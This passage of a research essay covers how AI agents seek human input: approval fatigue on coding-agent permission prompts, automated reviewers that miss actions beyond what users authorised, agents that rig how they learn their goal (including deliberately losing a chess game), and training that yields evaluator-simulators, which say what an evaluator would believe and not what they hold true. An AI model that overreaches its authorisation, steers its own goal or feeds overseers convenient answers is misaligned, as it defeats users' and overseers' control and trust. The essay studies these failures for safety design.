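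Taking a majority vote among several people reduces random mistakes. If three people are each right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. But a vote doesn't resolve a real disagreement. For one of the hard pairs, 53% of the answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, and nothing suggests that the 47% were mistakes.

### Approval by habit

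Coding agents often ask people for permission to run a command or open a file. The agents are asking for consent rather than information about the goal, but their requests show what happens when a system asks often.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled study of 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

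An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making automated review the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people may be more careful on real projects.

Automated review doesn't remove the need for clarification. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) may not want the agent to overwrite the change's history.

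People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said this, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

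Some prompts give people little information for judging a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these, and uninformative prompts in 31. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

Prompting users less often doesn't guarantee better answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing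 "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Method | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Some approvals were reasonable. Everyone who was asked under their own rules let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside its task but harmless. Letting the agent read private messages is harder to defend, and this happened in 19 of 35 cases under people's own rules, compared with 12 of 34 when people decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later,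 without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Asking fewer questions may therefore help only if each one gives people more to think about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, and suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that have people approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also show how the agent has understood the task. Developers also seem to want to be asked what they mean, since 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

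### Questions chosen for their answers

Even a careful overseer answers only the questions that the system asks. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a goal while already pursuing it. If one possible goal is easier to achieve than another, such an agent can gain by steering what it learns towards the easy one. (Fully updated deference is a different problem, in which the agent stops deferring because it expects to learn enough by other means.)

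Their example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker's goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother, because that is worth 10 rather than 1. Both parents would answer sincerely, but the child has in effect chosen its own goal. It would still ask the mother if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under either goal, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

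Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out this kind of steering. Let *P*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the agent assigns to reward function *R* after a history *h* of actions and observations. The learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

Σₕ *P*(*h* | policy) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*

is the same whatever policy it follows. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. What the child believes about its parents determines which conditions hold:

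| The child's belief | What choosing a parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career | Reveals their shared view | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Leaves the odds unchanged, but decides the goal if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the goal | Riggable |

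Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable one. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

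The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's view counted as correct. When the mother would say "banker", the agent walked over to hear her say it, although it could have gone straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. While it was undecided, it could count half the banker's reward, so it took the money for an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the correct goal, taking the money was worth −0.1, while going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

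The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write that goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to pursue the goal the person would have written had the agent never been switched on. However, the designers must define in advance what counts as asking and whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add that an agent can almost certainly rig a process that people can modify while it runs, so preventing manipulation conflicts with letting people correct the process later.

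Some of the designs described earlier largely avoid this problem. An assistance game treats the person's goal as a fixed fact, so the robot can't gain by changing it if its model of the person is right. CIGAsk's training compares the final answer with a question chosen before the conversation began. A model rewarded for the user's approval at the end would have more to gain from leading questions.

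Adding overseers can make it easier for a system to steer the answers it receives. When their opinions are split 53% to 47%, the system can often get either answer by choosing whom to ask. Designers should therefore decide who answers, and how to combine the answers, before the system asks anything.

Explanations carry a similar risk, because an agent could use them to argue for the answer it prefers. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer for this reason, and found that the reviewer did worse when it saw those messages and the results of the agent's actions. People still need some explanation to understand a raw command, but a source other than the agent could describe the command's consequences.

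### Whether a system reports its doubts honestly

If a system decides when to ask by reporting its own uncertainty, the report has to be honest. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable one. Developers usually can't see what the system considers probable, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges correct. This training may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

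In the earlier example of an engineer who labels code, perfect labels fit both an honest agent and a simulator of the engineer, so training may produce either. Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and wrongly approves ten that share a subtle flaw. The simulator scores 1,000, but an honest agent that judges code perfectly scores 990. The paper proves that when an agent can learn to predict the mistakes, as it can here, every fully capable agent will be a simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because no agent can learn to predict them.

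These results depend on several assumptions:

- Developers reward only the agent's behaviour, using what the evaluator can observe.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them.
- For the result about perfect labels, the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.
- For the result about predictable mistakes, the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

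The theorems show that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show how often real systems would be dishonest. Real training methods are more likely to produce some behaviors than others, and a question that pauses an agent affects more than the agent's reward.

They also don't directly cover reports of uncertainty. They concern plain assertions, such as "the sun is shining", and the paper distinguishes these from reports of probabilities. There are established ways to reward honest probabilities when somebody later learns the truth. Suppose a system believes that a picture has a 70% chance of showing a tank, and its penalty is the square of the gap between its report and the outcome (1 for a tank, 0 for none). If it reports *q*, its expected penalty is

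0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

This is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 0.7. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.3, so the honest report is the best one.

That works only if the recorded outcome is correct. If an engineer's verdict takes its place, the best report is the probability that the engineer will approve. The paper's more general lemma, about training that fits two goals equally well, also applies to questions. If developers reward a system for asking about cases that people recognise as ambiguous, "ask when uncertain" and "ask when people would expect a question" could fit the training equally well. The two goals differ on ambiguities that people overlook, such as Soares's happy-looking doll, where a question would be most valuable.

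This is a reason to measure a system's uncertainty from outside where possible, instead of training the system to report it. The KWIK algorithm and DivDis measure disagreement between hypotheses directly. They can miss an ambiguity, but they don't rely on a model to report disagreement honestly.

### Turning answers into decisions

A system can ask a good question, get a true answer and still draw the wrong conclusion. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) found this in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate a Bayesian program. The program keeps a probability for each possibility and asks the question that should provide the most information.

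They used three tasks. In the film task, the model learns a simulated user's tastes from ten comparisons and then recommends one of 40 other films. In the word task, it guesses at a secret word from a list of 40 and gets feedback on each letter. In the circuit task, it checks 18 of the 24 entries in a table and works out the rest.

One version of the model learned only the program's questions and decisions. Another also learned to write down the program's beliefs, such as which words were still possible, before acting.

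| Model | Circuits fully solved | Best film recommended | Average guesses to find the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 3.2% | 32.0 |
| Trained on actions only | 92.0% | 8.5% | 19.2 |
| Trained on actions and beliefs | 92.7% | 34.5% | 3.4 |
| The Bayesian program | 100% | 41.0% | 2.3 |

Writing down beliefs made little difference for circuits, where each reply is itself part of the final answer, but a large difference in the other tasks, where the model has to combine several replies. Giving the actions-only model the program's own film questions hardly changed its success, while applying an ideal calculation to the replies the model had collected itself raised success substantially. The model had gathered much of the information it needed but couldn't turn it into a recommendation.

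This is a reason to doubt that models mainly need training to ask questions. A reward for informative questions, like the one Deng and colleagues gave their clarifier, doesn't train an agent to use the replies. CIGAsk also rewards the final answer, so using the replies can at least increase the model's reward.

The benefit of written beliefs may be narrow. Models trained on two of the tasks did no better than the untrained model on the third, and the simulated respondents never changed their minds or misunderstood a question. Written beliefs can also preserve a mistake. In about 2% of the word games, the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and repeated the same guess until it ran out of attempts. Li and colleagues point out that the written beliefs include no measure of confidence, so nothing prompted the model to check its list. An overseer who could see the list might notice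 the missing word and restore it.
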